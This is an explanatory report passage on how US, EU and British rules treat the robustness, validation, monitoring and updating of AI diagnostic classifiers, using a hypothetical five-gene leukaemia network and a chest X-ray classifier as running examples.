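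In August 2026, FDA also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper does not replace the 2025 draft guidance, which covers classifiers like those described here.

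### What public summaries leave out

Hospitals cannot see a manufacturer's full file, so they have to rely on the public summary that FDA releases after most authorisations and on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes that list as based on publicly available information.

Two studies from 2025 found large gaps in these summaries. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues examined 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and about a quarter stated that the manufacturer had not done one. Among the devices with a study, fewer than a third had results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices.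 Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study design, and about 95% lacked demographic information.

Manufacturers can leave confidential information out of a summary, so a hospital can't tell whether something missing from the summary is also missing from the file. The 2025 draft would improve summaries by recommending that they describe the type of model, the development and test data, the patients' demographics and the statistical confidence of the predictions. Its list does not include results on altered inputs, so a manufacturer could follow it fully and still publish nothing about robustness.

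### Tests developed within one laboratory

Many gene-expression classifiers never go through FDA review, because a single laboratory develops them and runs them on samples sent to it. FDA long held that these laboratory-developed tests were medical devices but generally chose not to enforce its rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out that policy over four years. Laboratory organisations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations in September 2025.

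Laboratories still have to follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a federal law that sets standards for testing patient samples. A laboratory that introduces its own test must establish the test's accuracy, precision and reportable range, among other properties. These rules mainly cover analytical validation and do not require the laboratory to submit proof that results match patients' conditions before it starts reporting them. New York is stricter and reviews many such tests itself when they are used on patients from the state.

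A hospital could therefore train a leukaemia network, test it in its own laboratory and report the results to its own doctors without submitting any evidence to FDA. The original MammaPrint was also run in a single laboratory, and its maker could probably offer a similar test today without FDA review. A company that sells a kit or diagnostic software to other laboratories still needs authorisation. Published evidence matters more after the ruling, because there is no FDA decision summary for a test that a laboratory develops and runs itself, and the laboratory chooses what to publish.

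### Where a robustness proof could enter a file

In a submission, "verification" normally means what it does in software engineering, checking that the software meets its written specification. Engineers do this mostly with tests and code reviews, so calling a network verified does not imply that anyone has proved anything about it.

The 2025 draft's recommendations on validation and cybersecurity do not mention formal verification, and no public summary of an authorised diagnostic classifier seems to rely on a robustness proof. The draft does not rule out such proofs, however. FDA recommends that manufacturers put software verification results in the software documentation and other non-clinical tests under performance testing, and a proof could go in either place. It could also support the risk management file if the manufacturer lists measurement error as a hazard and uses the proof to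 show that a safeguard works.

For the leukaemia network, the manufacturer could proceed as follows:

1. It measures how far the five gene readings vary between runs, reagent lots and laboratories, and reports this as analytical validation.
2. It writes a requirement that variation within those limits must not change the class, and states the minimum share of test patients for whom this must hold.
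3. It runs a verifier on the locked network for every test patient and reports the proofs, the counterexamples and the undecided cases.
4. It reports sensitivity and specificity from a separate clinical study.

The proof in step 3 would show whether an error within the measured limits can change the result for this patient, which a precision study alone cannot show. It would not show that the limits are right, that the diagnosis is correct or that the patients in the study resemble those in other hospitals. If real measurement errors usually exceed ±11%, as in the earlier estimate, a reviewer would have good reason not to accept the existing proof as sufficient evidence of robustness.

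Proofs like those from NNV3, which show that rounding a network's parameters leaves the predicted class unchanged, might also support a software change, either when a manufacturer claims that the new version is equivalent to the earlier one or when FDA has agreed to the change in advance. Proofs could also go in the cybersecurity part of the file as evidence about deliberate attacks.

FDA reviewers would need the exact network, the stored normalisation values, the perturbation set, the name and version of the verifier and, ideally, confirmation from a second verifier. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss new validation methods with it before submission, and a manufacturer should ask then whether a proof could replace any of the usual tests or only add to them.

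## What European and British rules require

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a diagnostic classifier declares that its device meets the law and puts a CE mark on it. For most diagnostic devices, it first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has appointed to inspect manufacturers and their files. No EU agency authorises these classifiers the way the FDA does.

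### Which regulation and which class

The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) of 2017 covers tests on samples taken from the body, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of the same year covers most other devices. A gene-expression classifier falls under the IVDR even if the company sells only software, because the result comes from a blood or marrow sample. A chest X-ray classifier falls under the MDR. If a program combines both kinds of data, the manufacturer has to work out which kind mainly drives the result. The official guidance on classifying software covers such cases and was last revised on 17 June 2025, according to Sobande (2025).

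The IVDR has four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D. Tests for diagnosing cancer belong to class C, so the leukaemia network would too. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to a serious decline in health or to surgery, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. A program that reports collapsed lungs is probably in class IIb or III, depending partly on how doctors use its results.

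A notified body can issue a certificate without reading the evidence for every product it covers. For classes C and IIb, it must first examine the technical file of at least one representative device in each generic group, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group of national officials (MDCG, 2025). A company with several similar classifiers could therefore sell one whose robustness tests no outsider has checked yet.

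Many tests now in use have not been through this process. Under the directive that the IVDR replaced, manufacturers could certify most cancer tests themselves. Class C tests from that period can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions.

### The three parts of performance evaluation

The IVDR requires evidence of scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. Scientific validity is the link between what the test measures and the patient's condition. Analytical and clinical performance correspond roughly to the analytical and clinical validation that the FDA reviews. The table applies these three requirements to the published evidence on the leukaemia network.

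| Part | What the manufacturer must show | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | The activity of these genes differs between ALL and AML | The researchers identify the five genes only by number |
| Analytical performance | The test measures correctly and repeatably | No repeat measurements, but a proof for errors of up to ±11% |
| Clinical performance | The result matches the patient's disease | 32 of 34 patients classified correctly |

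The network would do poorly on all three. Its makers could easily name the genes, but a notified body would want studies linking each one to the type of leukaemia, or an explanation of why the combination works. This check could also help the reviewer notice a gene that reflects only a batch effect.

The analytical performance properties listed in the IVDR include precision, bias, detection limits, measuring range and interference from other substances. As in an FDA submission, the proof would supplement these measurements, not replace them.

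The list includes sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios for clinical performance. Manufacturers normally have to run a clinical performance study unless they can justify relying on other evidence. The EU has set numerical minimums for some class D tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV, but not for leukaemia classifiers. A notified body therefore judges a class C result against the manufacturer's claims and the state of the art.

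Guidance on the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) divides the clinical evaluation of software into valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. For an X-ray classifier, the first is usually easy to show, since doctors already diagnose conditions such as a collapsed lung from the image. Tests on blurred or overexposed images would fall under technical performance.

Hospitals that build their own tests face lighter rules. They must meet the IVDR's general safety and performance requirements, run a quality system and publish a declaration, but no notified body reviews the test, and they cannot pass it on to other organisations. These rules are still stricter than those in the United States, where the hospital's duties come mainly from laboratory rules.

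### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its main duties are these:

- The system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.
- The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it.
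- The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Backup plans and duplicate components are among the possible measures.
- The system must resist attempts to manipulate it, including tampering with the training data and inputs designed to make the network err.

Robustness in this sense is broader than the property a verifier proves, because it includes coping with a scanner that stops sending data or a nurse who enters the wrong patient number. Verification covers part of the third duty if the manufacturer bases the limits on measured errors. It also covers part of the fourth, because a proof holds whether a fault or an attacker changed the input.

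The Article contains no numbers, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to the manufacturer's judgment. Two other articles make it more demanding. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, as recommended earlier. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the manufacturer tested, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. European hospitals should therefore get information about robustness that most American public summaries leave out. But the stated levels will not be comparable if one manufacturer tests only mild blur and another tests severe blur.

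### How the AI Act combines with the device rules

The official answer is in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance on the European Commission's website. The MDCG prepared it with the Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states on the AI Act. The guidance is not legally binding and predates the 2026 changes to the Act.

Under this route, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it. The class C leukaemia network and the X-ray classifier qualify. Non-sterile class A tests and tests that a hospital makes for itself do not. A hospital could therefore build its own leukaemia network and avoid the notified body and Article 15. The AI Act doesn't change a device's class, since the class determines whether the Act's high-risk duties apply.

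Both sets of rules apply at once. The MDCG notes that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, while the Act does. Manufacturers can put everything into one technical file and one quality system, and the notified body checks the AI requirements during the ordinary device assessment. The rules on sampling files stay the same, so the gap described above extends to the evidence for Article 15.

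The guidance does not specify how much robustness evidence is enough. It treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as aspects of performance, which suggests that a manufacturer could report tests on degraded inputs alongside the analytical studies. It also leaves the choice of validation methods open, so a notified body could accept a formal proof without being required to understand it.

### August 2028 for diagnostic devices

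The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the MDR and IVDR, so the 2028 date applies to diagnostic devices. The table shows the dates that matter for these devices.

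| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products that other laws cover |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 and the other high-risk duties start to apply to diagnostic devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

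A program that ranks emergency patients by urgency could fall under both Annex I and Annex III. The European Union settled that such a device follows the device assessment procedure, and the 2025 guidance gives Annex I precedence. This suggests that the rules would apply from August 2028, though the Omnibus does not give a separate date for devices covered by both annexes.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave a network unchanged, even if a later study finds it fragile. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030. Many European hospitals are public, but whether they count as public authorities for this purpose may depend on national law.

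The first date in the table could matter most. The European Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act for a type of product if another law gives at least the same protection. The IVDR already requires precision and validated software, and manufacturers will probably argue that this makes Article 15 redundant. That argument seems strong for ordinary measurement error but is weaker for inputs designed to fool a network, which the device regulations do not mention, and for the duty to state robustness in the instructions.

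### The proposal to revise the device regulations

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the MDR and the IVDR. As published on 16 December 2025, it would have moved the two regulations to another part of Annex I, so that the high-risk rules no longer applied directly to medical devices. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the requirements would then have applied to devices only where a further Commission act required it.

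Medical Device Network reports that Parliament voted for this move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. But on 7 May, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the Council of member states agreed to leave the device regulations where they were, and the final Omnibus moved only machinery.

The rest of the proposal is still going through the legislature. The rapporteur, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, published a draft on 1 July with over 130 amendments, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which talks with the Council could begin. Until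 Parliament and the Council agree, the present regulations apply.

Several of the proposed changes would affect classifiers. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* lists a lower risk class for some software, and continuing risk-based reviews in place of certificates that expire after five years. A drop from class IIb to IIa would leave the AI Act's duties in place. A drop to class I would usually remove the need for a notified body, which is a condition for the system to count as high-risk, so Article 15 of the Act could stop applying.

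The proposal would also let manufacturers use more kinds of evidence. Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* mentions greater acceptance of bench tests, computer modelling, and published studies that have not been peer reviewed. Robustness proofs are a kind of computed evidence, so they could become easier to submit. The change could also encourage manufacturers to replace tests on images from a second hospital with tests on simulated blur or noise, which would be weaker evidence.

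Calea Europeană reports that the committee's members support removing duplicate requirements from the AI Act and the MDR, and that they want the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. The level of robustness evidence that Europe requires may therefore depend less on the vote than on technical texts that have not yet been published.

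### ISO/IEC 24029

Because the laws set no method for assessing robustness, manufacturers and assessors look to technical standards. The most relevant is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts assessment methods into statistical ones, such as measuring accuracy on altered images; formal ones, which give proofs; and empirical ones, such as field trials and expert judgement. In the process it describes, the assessor sets robustness goals, plans the tests, runs them, and decides whether the results meet the goals.

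Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Its central concept is the domain, the set of inputs over which a property has to hold. For local robustness, the domain is the perturbation set. Part 2 distinguishes four kinds of property. The assessor has to define the domain precisely, choose a property and a criterion for meeting it, and select a method that suits the network's design and type of data.

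| Property | What the assessor examines | Example from the leukaemia network |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same across the domain | The class does not change at ±11% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies across the domain | How far the margin can fall when all five readings vary |
| Relevance | How much each input influences the output | Whether a low reading of input 5 pushes AML samples towards ALL |
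| Reachability | Whether a system acting in several steps can reach an unwanted state | Whether a no-call and a repeat sample can still end in the wrong class |

The domain must specify which noise values are allowed, so an assessor following part 2 would have had to ask whether the leukaemia proof covers fractional percentages.

Part 2 does not set the size of the domain or the share of patients for whom the property must hold. A manufacturer can comply with a domain of ±1%, so an assessor has to compare the domain with the laboratory's measured variation.

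The series has no legal force of its own. A European manufacturer can cite it to show that its method follows the state of the art, and a notified body may find that persuasive, but neither has to use it.

### European harmonised standards

A standard gains legal weight in the EU once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal as harmonised. If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, authorities assume that its device meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). EN ISO 14971, the European version of the risk management standard, is listed under both device regulations. The regulations are stricter than the ISO text in one respect, since they require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, not just to a level the company finds acceptable.

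A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the equivalent standards for the AI Act. They cover subjects including risk management, quality management, data, bias and cybersecurity, and one covers accuracy and robustness. That standard will probably matter more to a classifier's maker than ISO/IEC 24029, because following it would give a presumption of conformity with the matching parts of Article 15. However, it is unlikely to contain limits for a gene-expression reading, because it must also cover credit scoring and machinery.

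The European Union gave the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers meet the AI Act and laws such as the IVDR together. If none is ready by August 2028, the duties will apply anyway, and manufacturers will have to persuade their notified bodies that the manufacturers' own tests are sufficient. Even with a finished standard, a class C test would still need a notified body, because the IVDR does not allow self-certification in that class.

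### Great Britain

England, Scotland and Wales have no counterpart to Article 15. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 there, which are still based on directives that the EU has replaced. An approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, checks only the tests on certain lists. These lists include tests for the prostate cancer marker PSA but not leukaemia classifiers. A company could therefore sell the leukaemia network in Great Britain by declaring for itself that the product complies, although the same product would need a certificate in France.

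That declaration has to cover accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility, so it addresses robustness to ordinary measurement error to some extent. However, nobody outside the company has to review the evidence before sale. In practice, many products arrive with a CE mark, which Great Britain accepts until at least June 2030 for devices that comply with the MDR or IVDR, so British patients benefit from the European assessment. Northern Ireland applies the EU device regulations directly, which is one reason the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the proposal to revise them.

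The government intends to replace the 2002 rules. According to Jones Day (2026), a law firm, the government's Life Sciences Sector Plan promises a reformed framework with a domestic approval route, and an International Reliance Framework that was due before Parliament by autumn 2026. Under the reliance framework, the MHRA would accept approvals from selected foreign regulators. A classifier could then reach British hospitals based on the FDA's review, including its flexible approach to robustness.

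In 2021 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published ten shared principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that testing should show how the device performs under clinically relevant conditions. The principles are not binding and do not define those conditions.

In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies try out products under its supervision and both sides learn what evidence is feasible to collect. The pilot focused on invented content in AI-generated text, explaining a program's predictions to doctors, and monitoring products after installation. One participant, Newton's Tree, brought a system that monitors other AI products for falling performance.

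These trials address reliability more than robustness, so they do little to help a manufacturer choose a perturbation set. A second group of products, announced in 2025, includes tools for diagnosing cancer and eye disease. Trials of those tools could show how results vary between scanners and laboratories, if the MHRA asks for that evidence.

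## Deployment limits, monitoring and updates

Evidence about a classifier covers only the patients, samples and equipment studied. The manufacturer has to set limits on use to match, and the hospital has to check that it can work within them. Once the classifier is in use, someone has to monitor whether its results get worse and work out which evidence still holds when the manufacturer updates the software.

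### From evidence to limits

Comparing the same samples on two machines shows which machines a laboratory may use, and dilution tests show the minimum share of tumour cells a sample must contain. For an image classifier, tests on degraded copies of images show the minimum image quality. ResNet-18 misclassified most motion-blurred tissue images, so a laboratory that used it would need software that rejects blurred images.

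The same safety margin can help set deployment limits, such as the minimum share of leukaemia cells in a sample. Suppose the developers have proved that the predicted class stays the same when each gene's reading is wrong by up to 0.51 log2 units, the range used earlier to cover measurement error. The gene from the earlier example is ten times as active in leukaemia cells as in healthy ones, so its reading drops by 0.51 units when the share of leukaemia cells falls from 90% to 60%. Dilution alone then uses the whole margin. At 80%, the reading drops by only 0.15 units. The developers could therefore set the minimum at 80% and extend the proof to readings up to 0.66 units (37%) too low, which would cover both dilution and measurement error.

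This minimum could exclude many patients, since the median share was only 83% even among the T-cell leukaemias that ALLCatchR2 classified with high confidence. Accepting more dilute samples would require a proof over a wider range and probably a network trained on diluted samples.

The calibration data limit which patients a classifier can be used for. If 20% of the calibration patients had AML and the rest had ALL, as in a children's hospital, a score of 0.95 for ALL would mean only a 54% chance of ALL in an adult clinic where 80% have AML.

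### A specification for a leukaemia classifier

The table specifies a hypothetical network that uses five genes to distinguish ALL from AML. The figures are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

| Subject | Limit | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Under 18, newly diagnosed acute leukaemia, not yet treated | All validation and calibration patients fitted this description, and 20% had AML |
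| Sample | Bone marrow, with RNA extracted within 48 hours | Readings from stored marrow stayed within measurement error for 48 hours |
| Leukaemia cells | At least 80% | Dilution tests, and a proof that covers readings up to 37% too low |
| Platform | One microarray and one scanner model, with the stored means and standard deviations | Every precision study used this equipment |
| Control sample | All five readings within 0.38 log2 units of their stored values | Three standard deviations of the variation between and within runs |
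| Stability | No-call if a permitted measurement error could change the class | A verifier checks each new sample |
| Unfamiliar samples | No-call if at most four of 99 reference samples lie as far from the training data | Distances measured on samples not used in training |
| Confidence | No-call below 0.95 | The calibration table, and a wrong treatment judged 20 times as harmful as a delay |
| Review | A haematologist confirms the result with microscopy and surface markers before treatment | 10 wrong results per 1,000 patients tested, of which other tests catch nine |

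The three no-call rules overlap, so the manufacturer has to report the total share of patients who get no result. The confidence rule alone withholds results from 15% of patients, and the rule for unfamiliar samples can withhold them from up to 5% of patients who do have one of the two diseases.

If other tests catch nine in ten errors, the review requirement lowers the expected number of wrongly treated patients to one per 1,000, the limit set earlier. American Medical Association guidance also opposes letting AI operate without oversight by a health professional, according to Healthcare Brew (2025).

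### Testing in the hospital before first use

In the United States, a laboratory that buys an authorised test must first show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range. Laboratories commonly do this by running stored samples with known diagnoses, but a small set reliably detects only large faults. If a local problem caused errors in 20% of samples, a laboratory testing 20 samples would have a 1% chance of seeing no errors. If the problem caused errors in 5% of samples, that chance would be 36%.

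Comparing the readings gives more information than counting errors. The laboratory can split 20 samples with the manufacturer's laboratory, and each can measure them in separate runs. With the variances assumed earlier for repeats and runs, the average difference for each gene has a standard error of 0.04 log2 units. The laboratory can therefore estimate an offset between the two sites to within about 0.08 units, or 6%, even if the offset is too small to change any of the 20 classes.

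If the offset is too large, the laboratory should correct its measuring process and leave the stored means alone.

Running the software with its results hidden from doctors, as the developers did in their prospective test, also checks practical matters, such as whether it attaches each result to the right patient.

### Watching the inputs and the no-call rate

A laboratory can monitor the inputs without knowing any diagnosis. A control sample in every run shows whether the reagents or the scanner have changed. If the laboratory accepts control readings within three standard deviations of their stored values, a single gene triggers a false alarm in 0.27% of runs, and at least one of the five genes does so in about 1.3%.

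The control does not reveal problems in how staff collect patients' marrow. Averages of patients' own readings can reveal such problems, but these averages also shift when the mix of patients changes. If a gene is four times as active in AML as in ALL, a rise in the share of AML patients from 20% to 30% raises the average by 0.2 log2 units, even though nothing is wrong.

A laboratory can also monitor the no-call rate without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Suppose 15% of samples got a no-call in validation, and the laboratory investigates any block of 100 samples with 25 or more no-calls, or with six or fewer. The lower limit matters because a faulty input can also make a network more confident and so reduce no-calls. If the true rate is still 15%, 1.1% of blocks trigger a false alarm, or about one every eight years at 100 samples a month.

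| True no-call rate | Chance that a block triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 25% | 54% |
| 30% | 89% |

The 15% is an estimate from 1,000 samples. If the true rate in validation was 17%, which those samples do not rule out, about 3% of blocks would trigger a false alarm.

Most hospitals see far fewer than 100 new cases of acute leukaemia a month, so a block could take a year or more to fill. A manufacturer can pool cases from many hospitals, but this hides local faults. If the rate doubles to 30% at one of 20 equally large hospitals, the pooled rate rises only from 15% to 15.75%.

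### When the true diagnosis arrives late or never

The no-call rate does not show confident errors, so the laboratory also has to compare the classifier's results with later diagnoses. In acute leukaemia, the diagnoses usually arrive within days or weeks because doctors order other tests anyway. But a haematologist who has already seen the classifier's result may be more inclined to agree with it, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

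If doctors come to rely on the classifier, they may order further tests only for patients whose results look odd. Suppose 12 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and doctors order further tests for 100 patients, including eight of the 12. The classifier's reports then match the further tests for 92% of the tested patients, while 98.8% of all reports are right. If doctors later order more or fewer tests, this match rate changes even if the classifier stays the same.

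To correct this, the laboratory can also send a random tenth of the other 900 patients for the full set of tests. If all 90 results agree, the error rate among the 900 could still be as high as 3.3%, or about 29 patients. One hospital would therefore need several years of such checks to confirm a small decline.

Clinicians may never learn whether a screening result was correct. A patient whom IDx-DR reports as free of serious retinopathy usually does not see a specialist, so a missed case may come to light years later or not at all. In leukaemia, response to treatment is a poor substitute for a confirmed diagnosis because, as Golub and colleagues noted, drugs for the wrong type of leukaemia can still produce a remission.

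Regulators may come to depend more on this kind of monitoring. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The idea applies to generative AI, but if the FDA extended it to classifiers like these, patients would depend on checks that are slow to detect small declines in performance.

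### What retraining does to earlier evidence

A robustness certificate applies only to the parameters for which it was proved. In the earlier two-input network, the diagnosis of the patient at (2, 1) stays the same for input changes of up to ±0.6. If retraining changes only the constant in the margin, from 0.2 to 0.1, the patient still gets the same class, with a margin of 1.1, but the limit drops to ±0.55. The earlier proof for ±0.58 covered the point (2, 0.42), but the margin there becomes −0.06 after retraining, so the network gives the other class.

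Retraining also invalidates the measured sensitivity and specificity, the calibration table, the no-call threshold and the tests on degraded samples. The measured repeatability of the raw readings, the reference diagnoses and the studies linking the genes to the disease remain valid because none of them involves the network. Smaller updates invalidate less. A proof about the predicted class remains valid after temperature scaling, but changing the means or standard deviations used for standardisation invalidates a proof that includes that step.

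Repeating the proofs after every update takes little computation for a network as small as the leukaemia classifier. Retesting on new patients is harder, because a claim that the error rate is below 1% requires at least 299 of them each time.

An update can change individual diagnoses. Two versions that each misdiagnose 5% of patients can disagree on as many as 10%. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning stored patient data on the new version and telling patients about clinically meaningful differences.

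### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes that step for changes that FDA has reviewed in advance. Congress gave FDA this power in December 2022. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final version of which National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. FDA published an earlier version in December 2024.

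The manufacturer submits the plan with its 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval application. The plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states whether each is automatic or manual, how often it will happen, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some hospitals.
2. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
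3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

FDA also recommends stating what triggers retraining, such as drift in the data, and whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version. If a new version fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change.

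Each new version should be compared with the original device as well as the one before it, so that small losses in performance don't accumulate unnoticed. If a plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to two points and compares each update only with the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing a test.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, gives the example of a skin-lesion program. A company could extend the program to more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum, but would need a new submission to use thermal images or to offer it directly to patients. The table applies the same reasoning to the leukaemia classifier.

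| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more children with AML, same microarray | Yes |
| A second scanner model that reads the same microarray | Yes, if the plan sets minimum specifications and a test |
| Replacing the microarray with RNA sequencing | Probably not, since it needs a new network and new precision studies |
| Adults, or patients in relapse | No, these patients are outside the intended use |
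| A new class, such as a molecular subtype | No, this is a new diagnostic claim |

A listed change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In one FDA example, a company retrains a ventilator program as planned but has to use a different reference standard, which alone puts the change outside the plan. The guidance is not binding, but a device that deviates from an authorised plan is generally illegal to sell.

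The plan could include a promise by the manufacturer to rerun the verifier on every test patient and release an update only if the share of patients with a robustness proof has not fallen. Hospitals would benefit if this promise appeared in the public summary, where FDA recommends describing the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements.

### Recalls and failures

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%), counting each combination of recall number and device as one recall. The table leaves out two of these recalls, which seem to concern changes after sale.

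| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

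These counts do not measure how often a neural network was at fault. AI is only one component of many of the devices, and a faulty sensor can also cause a measurement error. The study also excludes software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew that the agency could not confirm the numbers.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Fraser and colleagues followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall hazard, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Both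 studies cover largely the same devices, and neither shows that better validation would have prevented the recalls.

Recalls also miss gradual declines and faults at a single hospital. A March 2025 review in the journal *Healthcare*, cited by Healthcare Brew, found that AI programs with strong premarket evidence often perform worse in varied clinical settings. crossNN's weaker results in a later clinical evaluation fit this pattern, though a stricter reference standard may explain part of the drop.

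### Limits that users ignore

One objection to limits on use is that busy staff don't read labels. A laboratory may run a sample with 60% leukaemia cells because it has no better one, or test an adult because the machine is available. Ren and colleagues recorded incorrect use for 12 of 31 devices and estimated that it was linked to 3.33 times the recall hazard. The interval is wide (0.97 to 10.71), and incorrect use can mean something other than ignoring a limit.

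Software can enforce some limits by refusing to give a result, as Prosigna and IDx-DR do when a sample or photograph fails a quality check. The leukaemia classifier could read the microarray's barcode and check the scanner model, the control sample, the confidence score and how far the sample is from the training data. Staff could not skip these checks without altering the software.

Other limits depend on users entering accurate information. The software cannot verify whether a patient has already had chemotherapy, or whether the haematologist looked at the slide before approving the result. Taking the patient's age and treatment from hospital records would prevent some false entries. The software could also hide its result until the haematologist has recorded an independent opinion, but this would not ensure that the opinion was careful.

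Users can also get around a no-call by repeating the test. If a borderline sample has a 40% chance of passing the confidence threshold in each run, it has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three runs. The software should count the runs and combine their scores, so that users can't choose the run that passed.

Strictly enforcing deployment limits can harm patients if a hospital has no other test to offer. An override that requires a written reason lets a doctor decide and leaves a record for the manufacturer to review. The manufacturer can also use that record to spot false entries. If 40% of samples are recorded as having exactly 80% leukaemia cells, staff are probably entering the required minimum instead of the measured value.
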